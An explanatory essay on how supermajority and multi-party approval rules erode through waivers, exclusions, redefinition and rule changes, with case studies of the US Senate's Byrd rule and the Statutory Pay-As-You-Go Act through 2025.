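# How supermajority and multi-party approval rules hold up under pressure to waive them

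## Approval gates, waivers and the ways around them

An approval gate is a rule that allows an action only after a stated share of voters, or several named parties, approve it. Legislatures, missile crews, hospitals, space agencies and companies that release advanced AI models all use such rules. Many gates that count votes require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half, such as three-fifths or two-thirds. Messner and Polborn (2012) define a supermajority rule as one under which the status quo changes only if that larger share of the electorate votes for the change. Other gates name the people or bodies who must sign, and any one of them can stop the action by refusing.

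An amendment to India's constitution needs the votes of a majority of all members in each house of parliament and two-thirds of those present and voting. In a chamber of 500 where 450 members vote, the amendment needs 300 votes to meet the two-thirds requirement. If only 330 vote, two-thirds is 220, but the amendment still needs 251, a majority of all members. This requirement keeps a small group from passing an amendment when attendance is low.

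The crew of an American Minuteman missile is a good example of sign-off. When a launch order arrives, two operators must compare its code with a sealed copy and agree that the order is valid. The copy is kept in a safe with two locks, and each operator can open only one of them. Each operator also holds a launch key, and the two key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.

People adopt gates partly because they expect temptation later. A government, for example, gains today from spending that its successors will have to pay for. Grüner (2017), in *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits*, models this incentive to overspend and proposes a two-stage vote in which a deficit needs a supermajority in parliament. Unlike a flat ban, this rule allows a deficit when enough members think the spending is worth it.

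They also adopt gates to catch errors. A majority can form by accident, because some members are away or a rumour is going round that day. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), a paper on ranked ballots, lists two tasks for a supermajority requirement, to protect the status quo from "accidental majorities" and to stop a group from cycling between alternatives. Sign-off gates are for more mundane errors, such as a wrong dose or a bad line of code, in the hope that a second person sees what the first one missed. Errors matter more when nobody can undo them. In Messner and Polborn's model, voters who approve a project in the first period cannot undo it, while voters who wait learn more about how it would affect them and then vote again.

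### Six ways a gate stops binding

An approval gate can become ineffective without being repealed. For example, a hypothetical town's charter might require six of the nine council members to approve any loan above $1 million.

| Route | What happens | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | An open decision, under the rule's own terms, not to apply the gate in one instance | Using a clause in the charter, five members let one bridge loan through without six votes |
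| Exclusion | A provision keeps an action or its cost out of the count, so the gate never applies | The charter leaves out flood repairs, so a $3 million flood loan never needs six votes |
| Redefinition | A new measure or reading of the rule makes a non-compliant action count as compliant | The treasurer starts to subtract expected grants, and a $1.3 million loan becomes one of $900,000 |
| Non-referral | Nobody sends the case to the body that would have to approve it | The mayor signs a loan and never tells the council |
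| Change of the rule | Those with the power to do so alter or abolish the gate | Five members amend the charter so that five votes are enough for any loan |
| Formality | Signers still approve as required, but their approval no longer depends on what they find | Six members vote yes as always, having stopped reading the loan papers years ago |

An escape clause is a written provision that suspends a rule in defined circumstances, such as an emergency. Unlike a waiver, it takes effect when those circumstances arise, and it may cover every case while they last. A point of order is a legislator's formal objection that a bill or amendment breaks a rule. Some gates in legislatures apply only if a member raises a point of order, so a failure to object can have the same effect as non-referral.

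Waivers and rule changes are the easiest ways around an approval gate to count, because someone has to decide on them openly. An exclusion is visible in the rule's text, but often nobody counts the actions it exempts. If nobody refers an action for approval, there may be no record of the omission, and an approval given as a formality looks the same in the minutes as a careful one. A count of waivers is therefore at best a lower bound on how often a gate failed to constrain a decision.

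It can also mislead in the other direction. If a waiver takes as many votes as the gate itself, the action's supporters have shown the level of support the gate requires, and it would be odd to call that a failure. The five-vote waiver in the invented town is different because it lets five members do what the charter reserves for six.

### Who can change the rule

The rule-change threshold is the vote or consent needed to alter or abolish the gate itself, and it can be lower than the gate's own threshold. Until 2000, school bonds and taxes in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change the threshold for bonds with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered that threshold to 55 per cent in 2000. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

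Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this story to introduce a general theory, which they published in its final form in 2004. They describe a constitution as a pair of numbers (s, S). An ordinary change needs s votes, and a change to s itself needs S votes. The pair is "self-stable" if there is no alternative threshold s′ that S or more voters prefer to s. In symbols, with Uᵢ(s) for how well voter i expects to do under threshold s:

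#{i : Uᵢ(s′) > Uᵢ(s)} < S for every s′

Whether a pair is stable depends on which thresholds people want. In the model, voters choose the rule before they know what the next proposal will be. Each voter has some probability of favouring change, independently of the others, and gains 1 if her side wins and 0 if it loses. Her ideal threshold is therefore the smallest number k such that, if exactly k people favour the change, she is more likely than not to be one of them.

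Barbera and Jackson give the example of a ten-member body in which six reformers each have a 99 per cent chance of favouring a change and four cautious members each have a 1 per cent chance. If four people favour the change, they are almost surely all reformers, so a given reformer has about a two-in-three chance of being among them. If only three do, her chance falls to just under one half. Reformers therefore want a threshold of four votes, and by the same reasoning the cautious members want eight.

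Suppose the body starts with an approval threshold of eight votes. If six votes can change that threshold, the six reformers will lower it to four. If changing it takes seven votes, they fail and it stays at eight. The gate is equally strict in both cases, but whether it lasts depends on a one-vote difference in the threshold for changing it.

When a single threshold governs both ordinary decisions and changes to itself, only seven and eight are stable in the body of ten. A simple majority of six is unstable because the six reformers can use it to lower the threshold further. Barbera and Jackson also construct a society of five in which no threshold is stable. When the threshold is two, two voters can raise it to three, and the other three can then lower it back to two.

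The obvious fix is to set a separate, higher threshold, S, for changing the rule. Using a simple majority for ordinary business and unanimity for changing the rule is self-stable in every society the model covers, because someone always opposes raising the ordinary threshold and someone always opposes lowering it. But unanimity makes amendment nearly impossible, and most societies want some room to amend. The more familiar combination, a simple majority for ordinary business and two-thirds for changing the rule, is not always stable. In a body of 16 where 11 members are very likely to want change, those 11 would vote to lower the ordinary threshold below one half, and they make up more than two-thirds of the body. Roughly, the combination lasts if at least a third of voters do not want to lower the ordinary threshold and at least a third do not want to raise it.

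This theory concerns people who vote on rules in calm conditions, but pressure usually comes later, when everybody knows which bill is at stake. Barbera and Jackson argue that a vote on the rule at that stage changes nothing, because supporters with enough votes to meet the threshold win anyway, and those without enough also lack the votes to lower it. This argument holds only if both votes have the same threshold. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes of 100 and a rule change needs only 51. A group of 55 cannot pass the bill under the existing rule, but it can lower the threshold and then pass the bill. The effective threshold is therefore 51, and what holds the 55 back is mostly the thought that they will be in the minority some day. The written threshold for changing a rule may also differ from the one that applies in practice. Barbera and Jackson list the US Senate as having a 60 per cent threshold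 for bills and a 67 per cent threshold for rule changes, though a simple majority has since cut back the filibuster (the power of a minority to block a vote by prolonging debate).

The model treats all voters as interchangeable, but a sign-off gate gives each named party its own veto, so the question for those gates is who can replace a signer or remove one from the list. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) raises a more basic objection, as it doubts that the two levels can be kept apart at all. Whoever controls ordinary decisions usually controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the higher rule a "dead letter". A majority that lacks the votes to abolish a review board may still be able to cut its staff or appoint allies to it. The paper argues that this is possible without showing how often it happens, but it seems right that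 a high S protects only against changing the rule and leaves the other five routes open.

### Why a majority would tie its own hands

In Barbera and Jackson's model, if all voters have the same probability of wanting change, simple majority is the stable rule (with an even number of voters, a threshold of exactly half is also stable). This holds even if the voters are all very cautious, since each expects to be in the larger group whichever way a vote goes. So the model can explain why a group might end up with a supermajority rule only if its members differ in how likely they are to want change.

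Dal Bó (2006), in *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility*, gives temptation as a reason. Suppose a central bank promises low inflation. Once firms and workers have set wages based on that promise, a burst of inflation would raise employment for a while, so the bank has a motive to break its word. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best after others have acted on it. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that the public appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Dal Bó worries that officials also decide matters where no such temptation exists, and that a conservative appointee would make decisions on those matters that the public considers wrong.

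His alternative is a large committee of randomly appointed members who vote after seeing what shock has hit the economy. Under a supermajority rule, policy changes only if fairly reluctant members agree, so the decisive voter is more conservative than the median member. The committee can therefore resist a mild temptation but still respond to a serious shock. An earlier working paper, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), describes the mechanism as a bias towards the status quo that offsets the temptation. When a question involves no time inconsistency, the committee can return to simple majority.

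Dal Bó finds that the best threshold is higher when the temptation is stronger, when the economy is less volatile and when members' preferences are more alike. In Barbera and Jackson's theory, similar preferences lead to simple majority instead. The results differ because Dal Bó's voters face a temptation. Like-minded voters tend to be tempted at the same time, so it takes a very high threshold to require the vote of anyone who resists. Without the temptation, the two theories agree.

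Dal Bó also shows that, under certain conditions on preferences, a simple majority choosing the rule would pick the supermajority that suits its median member. This suggests that a majority could agree to set up a gate, but not that it would keep one, because it chooses the rule before the temptation to waive it arrives. If the same majority can repeal the rule afterwards, the rule does little to bind it. A related corollary in the 2002 paper is that the model offers a theory of why constitutional reform typically needs a supermajority.

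### How small chances add up

Suppose that each year there is a chance w that somebody waives a gate. If w is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one waiver in T years is

1 − (1 − w)^T

If an approval rule has a 5 per cent chance of being waived each year, the chance that it will have been waived at least once passes one half in the fourteenth year, reaching about 51 per cent. Over the same period, the chance is 13 per cent at an annual rate of 1 per cent, and 77 per cent at an annual rate of 10 per cent.

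Both assumptions are doubtful. A first waiver may make the second easier, and emergencies affect many gates at once. An average can also hide large differences between gates. If half of all gates are never waived and the other half have a 10 per cent chance each year, the average is still 5 per cent, but 39 per cent of gates will have had at least one waiver after fourteen years, instead of 51 per cent. The chance of a waiver also depends on how often a gate comes up. A gate that comes up 20 times a year, with a 1 per cent chance of waiver each time, has an 18 per cent chance of a waiver in the first year and a 94 per cent chance over fourteen years. A claim that a body "rarely" waives its rule therefore means little unless we know how often the rule came up.

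For sign-off the arithmetic concerns missed faults. Let each of two signers miss 10 per cent of faults. An independent check is one whose maker does not know or rely on the first checker's answer. If both checks are independent, and a fault that fools one signer is no more likely than any other to fool the second, the pair misses 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Now let the second signer copy the first nine times in ten, whether or not there is a fault, and check properly the remaining time. The pair then misses

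0.10 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.091

or 9.1 per cent. The second signature was supposed to remove nine-tenths of the missed faults and it removes about one-eleventh of them.

Adding signers helps little if they mostly copy the first. If each signer working alone misses 10 per cent of faults, two independent signers together miss 1 per cent, but ten signers miss 4.3 per cent when each later one copies the first nine times in ten. Two people with the same training may also share a blind spot, even if they work in separate rooms. If 5 per cent of all faults are invisible to both, and each still misses 10 per cent overall, the pair misses about 5.3 per cent. Requiring a second signer stops more sound proposals too, which helps to explain why people want waivers. If each signer wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound proposals, two independent signers between them stop almost 10 per cent.

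### Telling a formality from a working check

How often signers refuse proposals proves little about how carefully they review them. If a board approves 98 of 100 proposals, its members may not be reading them. But applicants may also know what the board rejects and withhold their worst ideas, or the staff may have sent thirty proposals back for repair before the formal vote. A high refusal rate also proves little, because a board that rejected a fifth of proposals at random would look strict.

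Approval may still be a formality when many people sign. Reading a file properly takes effort, but all the signers share the benefit, so each has some motive to leave the work to the others. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, review the theory of committees whose members need information that takes effort to gather. They conclude that habits that look wasteful, such as excessive caution and delay, can partly correct poor incentives. So a slow approval body isn't necessarily a bad one, and speeding it up may remove what made its members read the files.

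The most direct evidence comes from planting known faults in the material and counting how many the signers catch. The test needs enough faults, since a signer who misses 10 per cent of them will still catch all ten in a ten-fault test about 35 per cent of the time. A test with fifty faults is much more informative. Two independent signers of the kind described above would let through at most one of the fifty in 91 per cent of such tests, while a pair with the copying habit would do so in only 5 per cent. Signers must not know which cases are tests, and in some settings a planted fault could hurt somebody if it slipped through.

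Where planting faults is too risky, an observer can watch whether the second person works out an answer before seeing the first person's, as researchers have done with medication checks in hospitals. This shows whether the second check is done independently, but not whether both people would miss the same error, and people may behave better when watched. Records of the changes reviewers demand are easier to collect. If reviewers regularly send proposals back and the revised versions are safer or sounder, then the approvals depend on what the reviewers find, even if the final vote is always yes. Someone has to read the changes, though, because a reviewer can demand many changes that only correct punctuation.

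Refusals under pressure are the rarest and most relevant evidence of whether a gate will hold. Turning down a proposal that a superior wants, with money already spent and a deadline close, shows more about a signer than turning down a weak proposal on a quiet day. Pressure can also work without leaving much of a trace. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows that an outsider who offers incentives to a committee can steer its vote at no cost. One way is to promise each member a large sum if her yes vote is decisive and a trivial sum if it isn't. Each member then does better by voting yes whatever the others do. Everyone votes yes, so no single vote is decisive under a majority or two-thirds rule, and the outsider owes almost nothing. If every signature is required, every yes is decisive and the outsider has to pay each member the large sum.

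## The Byrd rule in the US Senate

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of its 100 votes, because it takes that many to end debate. Budget reconciliation, a procedure created by the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, lets a simple majority pass changes to tax and spending law. Congress first adopts a budget resolution, which gives certain committees targets for raising or cutting revenue and spending. The committees draft the changes, and the Budget Committee combines them into one bill. The Senate can debate that bill for at most 20 hours, so opponents cannot block it by prolonging debate. Between 1980 and August 2022, 23 such bills became law.

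Committees soon used reconciliation for provisions that had little to do with the budget. In October 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 such items in a single bill and proposed a rule against them. The Senate adopted it by 96 votes to 0, and Congress made it permanent in 1990. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to "extraneous" matter in a reconciliation bill, and 60 senators must then agree to keep it. The rule protects the Senate's 60-vote requirement for ending debate, because a majority could otherwise put almost any law into a reconciliation bill.

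In its guide to the Byrd rule, the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan staff that works for Congress, lists six grounds, any one of which makes a provision extraneous.

| A provision is extraneous if | Example |
|---|---|
| (A) it changes neither spending nor revenue | In 2017 the chair struck the words "Tax Cuts and Jobs Act", the bill's short title |
| (B) it costs money and the committee responsible has missed its budget target | In 1996 a new Medicaid fund fell because the Finance Committee had not found enough savings |
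| (C) it lies outside the committee's jurisdiction | In 2015 an amendment on background checks for gun buyers fell from a health bill |
| (D) its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its other effects | In 2021 an increase in the federal minimum wage fell |
| (E) it adds to the deficit in years after those the bill covers | In 2003 an amendment fell that would have ended the tax increases paying for a tax cut |
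| (F) it changes Social Security | In 2015 drafters removed language on Social Security numbers before the floor debate |

Under an exception to Ground A, a Senate provision with no measured budgetary effect can stay in the bill if four senators certify, for example, that it will probably save money, though nobody can yet estimate how much. The four are the chair and senior minority member of both the Budget Committee and the committee that wrote the provision, so either party can block the certification.

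### From private advice to a vote of 60

Enforcement starts before the bill reaches the floor. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, goes through the draft with staff and warns them about text that looks extraneous. People in the Senate call this review the "Byrd bath". Senators can then remove the text, rewrite it, or leave it in and risk a point of order on the floor.

On the Senate floor, the Byrd rule is enforced only if a senator raises a point of order against specific text, which can be as short as one word. Before the chair rules, another senator may move to waive the rule for that text, which takes 60 votes. Without a waiver, the chair rules based on the parliamentarian's advice. If the chair sustains the point of order, that text is removed from the bill and the rest stays. Any senator can appeal the ruling, but overturning it also takes 60 votes.

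A waiver and a successful appeal both keep the text in the bill, but only the appeal changes what counts as extraneous from then on, because overturning the chair sets a precedent. When the Senate votes for a waiver, it accepts that the text breaks the rule and lets it through once.

Supporters who can muster 60 votes for a waiver could usually have passed the same provision in an ordinary bill.

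### Nine waivers, all before 2000

In *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022), the Congressional Research Service counted the floor actions that cited the Byrd rule by name from 1985 to August 2022. Senators raised 83 points of order, and the chair sustained 73 of them at least in part. They also offered 69 motions to waive the rule, and nine succeeded. Of the 60 that failed, 23 had at least 51 votes in favour.

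Nine of the 38 motions that senators offered through 1999 succeeded, but all 31 offered from 2000 to August 2022 failed. If each later motion had independently had the earlier success rate of 24 per cent, the chance of 31 straight failures would have been about one in 4,400. So something changed, but the totals combine two kinds of motion with very different prospects. The Congressional Research Service's list of individual votes can be used to separate them.

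| Successful waiver motions | Through 1999 | 2000 to August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| To keep text already in the bill | 8 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| To allow an amendment from the floor | 1 of 22 | 0 of 27 |
| Total | 9 of 38 | 0 of 31 |

Senators almost never won a waiver for a floor amendment in either period. Through 1999, they won half the waivers they sought for text already in the bill, but they have rarely sought one since. If the 31 later motions had succeeded at the earlier rate for each kind, about three would have passed, compared with seven at the earlier overall rate. The shift toward floor amendments therefore accounts for more than half of the drop. The rest suggests that 60 votes have become harder to find, but the evidence is thin because only four of the later motions were for text already in the bill.

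Those four motions are nevertheless the best evidence that the rule binds, because all of them failed despite majority support. In 2022, for example, 57 senators voted to keep a provision on insurance coverage of insulin, but the chair struck it. A motion on balanced-budget procedures came even closer before 2000, failing 59 to 41.

Many other rejections are weak evidence that the rule withstood pressure, because the motions had no chance of passing. One amendment on drug prices in 2022 got a single vote in favour. In 2010 nine Republican amendments to a health bill needed waivers, including one to enrol members of Congress in Medicaid, and none got more than 45 votes. Amendments like these put opponents on the record even when they fail.

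The count also leaves out two occasions when senators set the rule aside by other means. In July 2000 they let a tax credit for married couples through by unanimous consent, which had the same effect as a waiver. In 1987, when the rule was still temporary, Congress wrote into its budget resolution that certain deficit-reduction legislation "shall not be considered to be extraneous". Because a budget resolution needs only a simple majority, a majority could exempt legislation from the rule in advance.

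On 30 June 2025, the Senate rejected at least four more motions to waive the Byrd rule, by votes of 56–44, 47–53, 53–47 and 42–58, according to the Congressional Record. All four concerned floor amendments to that year's reconciliation bill. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2025) also recorded a failed budget waiver with 54 votes in favour, but did not name the rule at issue. From 2000 to 30 June 2025, the Senate rejected at least 35 motions to waive the Byrd rule and approved none.

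### Repairs before the vote

The rule has most of its effect before anyone votes. In 1993 senators raised seven points of order under it. Before the final vote that year, the chair of the Senate Budget Committee said that staff had removed more than 150 items from the bill for fear of the rule. Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House's tax-writing committee, complained that his side had lost more than 80 pages of Medicare text, most of it minor and uncontroversial.

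Senators raised no points of order under the rule in 2001, but it still changed that year's main tax law considerably. Permanent tax cuts add to deficits after the years a bill covers, so without offsetting savings they are extraneous under ground E. Congress therefore made the cuts expire within ten years. In 2017, it similarly set the tax cuts for individuals to expire, but made the cut in the corporate rate permanent by pairing it with other changes that raised revenue. A count of floor actions would miss the rule's effect in 2001, one of the years when it mattered most.

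The 2010 health reform is a less clear case. Democrats passed the main bill in the Senate with 60 votes in December 2009, then lost a seat and could no longer end debate on a revised version. They used reconciliation only for a 55-page follow-up bill, compared with 906 pages for the main bill. They had tried the ordinary route first partly because the Byrd rule might have stripped many provisions from a large reform sent through reconciliation. Points of order still removed two short provisions on student grants from the follow-up bill.

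Sometimes a redraft gives the majority most of what it wanted. In 2015 the House voted to repeal the individual mandate, a legal duty to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. The parliamentarian advised that repeal was extraneous under ground D, because the budgetary effect was small compared with a policy that covered some 270 million people. The Senate then kept the duty but cut the penalty to zero. The parliamentarian accepted this, reasoning that the penalty was budgetary and that Congress had adjusted it through reconciliation before. Some people argued that the two versions were effectively the same policy.

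The House can also fix a bill before sending it to the Senate. In 2025 it passed its reconciliation bill but held it back while the parliamentarian reviewed it, then removed text that could have made the bill lose its protection from unlimited debate in the Senate.

No published figure measures the rule's full effect. The Congressional Research Service considers deterrence difficult or impossible to measure accurately and does not try. Advice that senators follow before the debate sets no formal precedent, so there is no full record of what they gave up. The tax cuts' expiry dates are strong evidence that the rule constrained policy, because supporters openly argued for making the cuts permanent. The zero penalty suggests that on other questions a majority could work around the rule with careful drafting.

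### A new baseline, 30 June 2025

The individual tax cuts of 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. Republicans, who then held the Senate, wanted to make them permanent through a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Doing so was open to objection on ground E, and also on ground B because it cost more than the budget resolution allowed.

The estimated cost of extending a tax cut depends on the baseline, the forecast against which analysts measure a bill. If a cut worth $100 billion a year expires in December, a "current law" baseline assumes that tax revenue will rise again in January, so extending the cut costs $100 billion a year. A "current policy" baseline assumes that the cut continues, so extending it costs nothing.

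The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the tax part of the bill against two baselines. Under its usual baseline, which follows current law, the tax part would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034, and more in later years. The budget resolution's limit was $1.5 trillion. Republicans pointed out that with current tax policy as the baseline, the estimate was a saving of about $507 billion. The two estimates differ by roughly $4 trillion, although the taxes people would pay are the same in both.

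Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose the current policy baseline. The majority leader, John Thune, then raised points of order under grounds B and E against his own party's text, evidently to obtain rulings that it complied. The presiding officer rejected both and explained, on ground B, that he would find no violation unless the Budget Committee asserted one through its chairman. Democrats appealed both rulings, and the Senate upheld each by 53 votes to 47.

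In the terms used for approval gates, this was a redefinition. Nobody asked the Senate to waive the rule for the tax cuts. A waiver would have taken 60 votes. The Congressional Record for that day includes other votes on the same bill for comparison.

| Question | Vote | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the rulings that the tax cuts complied (two votes) | 53–47 | 41 | Upheld |
| Waive a ban on imposing unfunded costs on states | 51–48 | Simple majority | Waived |
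| Waive the Byrd rule for an amendment cutting some states' Medicaid funding | 56–44 | 60 | Failed |
| Waive the Byrd rule for an amendment on proof of citizenship for Medicaid | 53–47 | 60 | Failed |

The 41 in the first row follows from the 60-vote requirement for overturning a ruling. That requirement normally protects the Byrd rule. If 51 senators could overrule a chair who had found a provision extraneous, a majority would never need a waiver. A simple majority has used appeals of that kind to cut back the filibuster. In this case, however, the chair had ruled that the text complied, so the requirement protected the new baseline. Opponents of the baseline had 47 votes. The ruling would have stood even if 12 of its supporters had joined them, for a total of 59 votes to overturn it.

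The requirement made no difference that day, since 53 votes would also have upheld the rulings under a simple majority rule. It would matter if the majority party were split over a chairman's figures.

The legal argument depended on Section 312 of the Budget Act, which provides that the Senate shall determine levels of spending and revenue "on the basis of estimates made by" its Budget Committee. Republicans read this as letting the committee's chairman choose the baseline, and Graham said the parliamentarian agreed that the choice was his. Republicans also said that Congress had adopted the baseline in that year's budget resolution, and they cited three precedents: a farm bill in 2008, the extension of earlier tax cuts in 2012, and a change to the scoring of Head Start, a programme for young children, in 2022.

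Democrats based their argument mainly on past practice. Jeff Merkley, their senior member on the Budget Committee, said that no chairman had ever used this power to create a baseline for a reconciliation bill. He also said that Head Start had never been part of a reconciliation bill and that the official cost estimate in 2012 had used current law. The Congressional Research Service's list of reconciliation bills partly supports his account, since it includes none from 2008 or 2012.

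The Republican reading is stronger on who decides, because Section 312 plainly gives the estimates to the committee. But the section does not specify a baseline, and Merkley's objection on that point is reasonable. A chairman's power to estimate a bill's cost does not obviously include the power to choose a baseline under which a permanent tax cut costs nothing. The Senate has now accepted that it does, and future chairmen of either party can cite the ruling.

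A new baseline weakens some grounds of the Byrd rule more than others. Grounds B and E compare a bill's cost with a limit, so the Budget Committee's chairman can decide how strict they are. Ground D requires a judgement about whether a provision is mainly budgetary, which a new baseline does not settle. Three of the four Byrd rule waivers that failed on 30 June involved ground D. A majority was therefore able to remove $4 trillion in costs from the estimate but unable, on the same day, to add a change to Medicaid that 56 senators supported.

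### Waivers by simple majority in the House

The Byrd rule applies only in the Senate. The House has its own budget rules, which it can waive much more easily (Saturno and Lynch, 2024, *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process*). Before it debates a major bill, the House usually adopts a special rule, a resolution from its Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate. The special rule can waive any or all budget points of order. It passes by simple majority, so a majority large enough to pass the bill can normally waive the points of order against it first.

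A House rule first adopted in 1995 requires three-fifths of those voting to approve an increase in federal income tax rates. The House can waive this requirement too by adopting a special rule, which takes only a simple majority.

House members have also tried to loosen the Senate's rule. After the cuts of 1993, the chairman of the House Budget Committee introduced a bill to stop the Byrd rule from applying to conference reports, the compromise texts that both chambers vote on. Fifteen House committee chairmen also lobbied against a Senate proposal to reaffirm the rule. Neither proposal became law, and the rule stayed as it was.

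The Byrd rule's 60-vote requirement for waivers has no expiry date. The same requirement is temporary for many of the Senate's other budget rules. Saturno and Lynch record that it lapsed for those rules on 30 September 2002. The Senate restored it for most of them 16 days later.

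## The pay-as-you-go law that has never triggered a cut

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, or Statutory PAYGO, requires the president to cut spending if the tax and spending laws counted under it add to the deficit. The cuts must make up the difference. Unlike the Byrd rule, the act does not depend on a senator's objection. President Obama signed it on 12 February 2010, in a bill that also raised the federal debt limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010* (2010).

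This act requires no extra approval to pass a law that increases the deficit. Approval is needed only afterwards, when Congress must pass another law to stop the resulting cut, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate.

### Two scorecards and a year-end test

The act covers taxes and mandatory spending, which continues from year to year without a new vote (such as Medicare or farm subsidies). It leaves out annual appropriations, Social Security, the Postal Service and interest on the debt. It also does not count spending increases that happen under existing law, as when a recession makes more people eligible for Medicaid.

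The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, keeps two running tallies, called scorecards, of what new laws cost. One covers five years and the other ten, and the office spreads the total cost evenly across each period. If a session's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, the office enters $2 billion in each year of the five-year scorecard and $4 billion in each year of the ten-year one. Entries stay on the scorecards until their years have passed, so each session starts with the balances from earlier sessions.

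When the session ends, only the figure for the current budget year matters. If either scorecard shows a net cost for that year, called a debit, the president must order a cut equal to the larger debit, which is $4 billion in this example. Savings on one scorecard do not cancel costs on the other. *Addressing the Statutory PAYGO Scorecard*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, gives the example of a law that costs $8.4 billion over five years and would leave a debit of about $1.7 billion, even though it saves $2.1 billion over ten.

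The cut is the same percentage for every non-exempt programme, except that Medicare payments can fall by no more than 4 per cent. Exempt programmes include Social Security, veterans' benefits, Medicaid, food assistance and income support for poor elderly and disabled people, according to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *FAQs on PAYGO* (2020).

### How $17 trillion stayed off the scorecard

No president has ever ordered a cut under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Deficits still rose. From 2010 to 2025, Congress excluded some or all of the effects of 82 laws from the scorecards, and five laws erased balances already there. The amounts below are in trillions of dollars, rounded.

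| Route | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions in the original act, mainly for existing policies | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Emergency designations | 2.09 | 2.04 |
| Exclusions written into later laws | 4.70 | 7.83 |
| Balances erased | 4.88 | 6.85 |
| Total | 12.07 | 17.07 |

These totals are in nominal dollars. The two columns overlap, so they cannot be added together. The totals also do not count votes to waive the rule. Seven of the 82 laws turned out to have no effect on the scorecards, and others saved money. For instance, Congress excluded a 2015 transport law that reduced deficits by $71 billion over ten years. Five laws account for about four-fifths of the ten-year amount excluded, and two account for almost all of the amount erased.

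The original exclusions covered the cost of extending certain tax cuts and Medicare payments to doctors, but only in laws passed by the end of 2011. Laws passed in 2010 added $899 billion to deficits over the first scorecard's period, but after exclusions and emergency designations the scorecard recorded a saving of $55 billion. When the allowance for tax cuts ran out, Congress wrote a new exclusion into the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012. That act kept $3.9 trillion off the ten-year scorecard, more than any other law.

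An emergency designation is a sentence in a bill that keeps an item's cost off both scorecards by labelling it an emergency requirement. If a senator objects to the label, keeping it takes three-fifths of the Senate, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 2, §933*, an annotated copy of the statute. Congress has excluded $2.09 trillion in this way, 99 per cent of it in 2010 and 2020. The 2020 laws responded to the pandemic. The largest item from 2010 was a tax and unemployment law, which is harder to call an emergency. Congress has used the label very little since 2020, perhaps because it can exclude a cost without claiming an emergency.

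Congress has avoided cuts mostly through the last two routes in the table, neither of which the 2010 act provides for. It can use them because a later law can override an earlier one. They resemble waivers, but the power to grant them comes from outside the act.

### From $529 billion to zero

The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* shows that laws passed in 2025 added $2.646 trillion to deficits through 2030, an average of $529 billion a year over five years. The ten-year scorecard showed a debit of $444 billion a year. The required cut is the larger of the two debits, so for fiscal year 2026 it was $529 billion. Nearly all of that came from the year's reconciliation law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The other 33 laws on the scorecard together added less than $5 billion to deficits through 2030.

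No cut followed, because the law that reopened the government in November 2025 after a shutdown included a clause stating that the pay-as-you-go balances "shall be zero".

The administration also disputed the debit itself, arguing that the reconciliation law had saved $1.4 trillion over the period when measured against a current policy baseline like the one the Senate had accepted in June. But the PAYGO Act prescribes its own baseline, so the Office of Management and Budget listed the $1.4 trillion saving in the entry for the law and still included the cost of the tax cuts in the totals. A baseline written into statute was harder to redefine than one left to a committee chairman, but this was not a severe test because Congress had already voted to erase the result.

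### Moving the exemption to another bill

The sponsors of a deficit-increasing bill can usually add a sentence that keeps its cost off the scorecards. This is risky in a reconciliation bill because the sentence changes neither spending nor revenue and could need 60 votes to survive the Byrd rule. In 2017, Congress instead put the tax bill's exemption in a separate law enacted on the same day, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025) describes.

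After the American Rescue Plan, a pandemic relief law of March 2021, Congress postponed the debits. A December 2021 law moved the 2022 debits to 2023, and a law passed a year later moved the 2023 and 2024 debits to 2025, leaving four years of debits due at once. The Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2025) gives the balance carried into 2025 as $1.698 trillion. In December 2024 Congress set that balance to zero as well.

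Moving the exemption to a separate bill does not lower the threshold, since that bill normally needs 60 votes too, but it changes what a senator gives up by voting no. Refusing to waive the Byrd rule would have removed one sentence from a tax bill, whereas blocking the exemption in November 2025 meant voting against reopening the government. In the House, Representative Thomas Massie submitted an amendment to remove the exemption, but it was not scheduled for a vote, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*. The group also thinks many lawmakers don't realise these clauses are in the bills they vote for.

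### A penalty too large to use

The clauses pass partly because the spending cuts would fall on Medicare payments, farm subsidies, some defence spending and aid to crime victims, which members of both parties want to protect. The cuts would also leave in place the law that caused the debit. If a senator who had opposed the tax cuts in July had insisted on the spending cuts in November, the tax cuts would still have stood.

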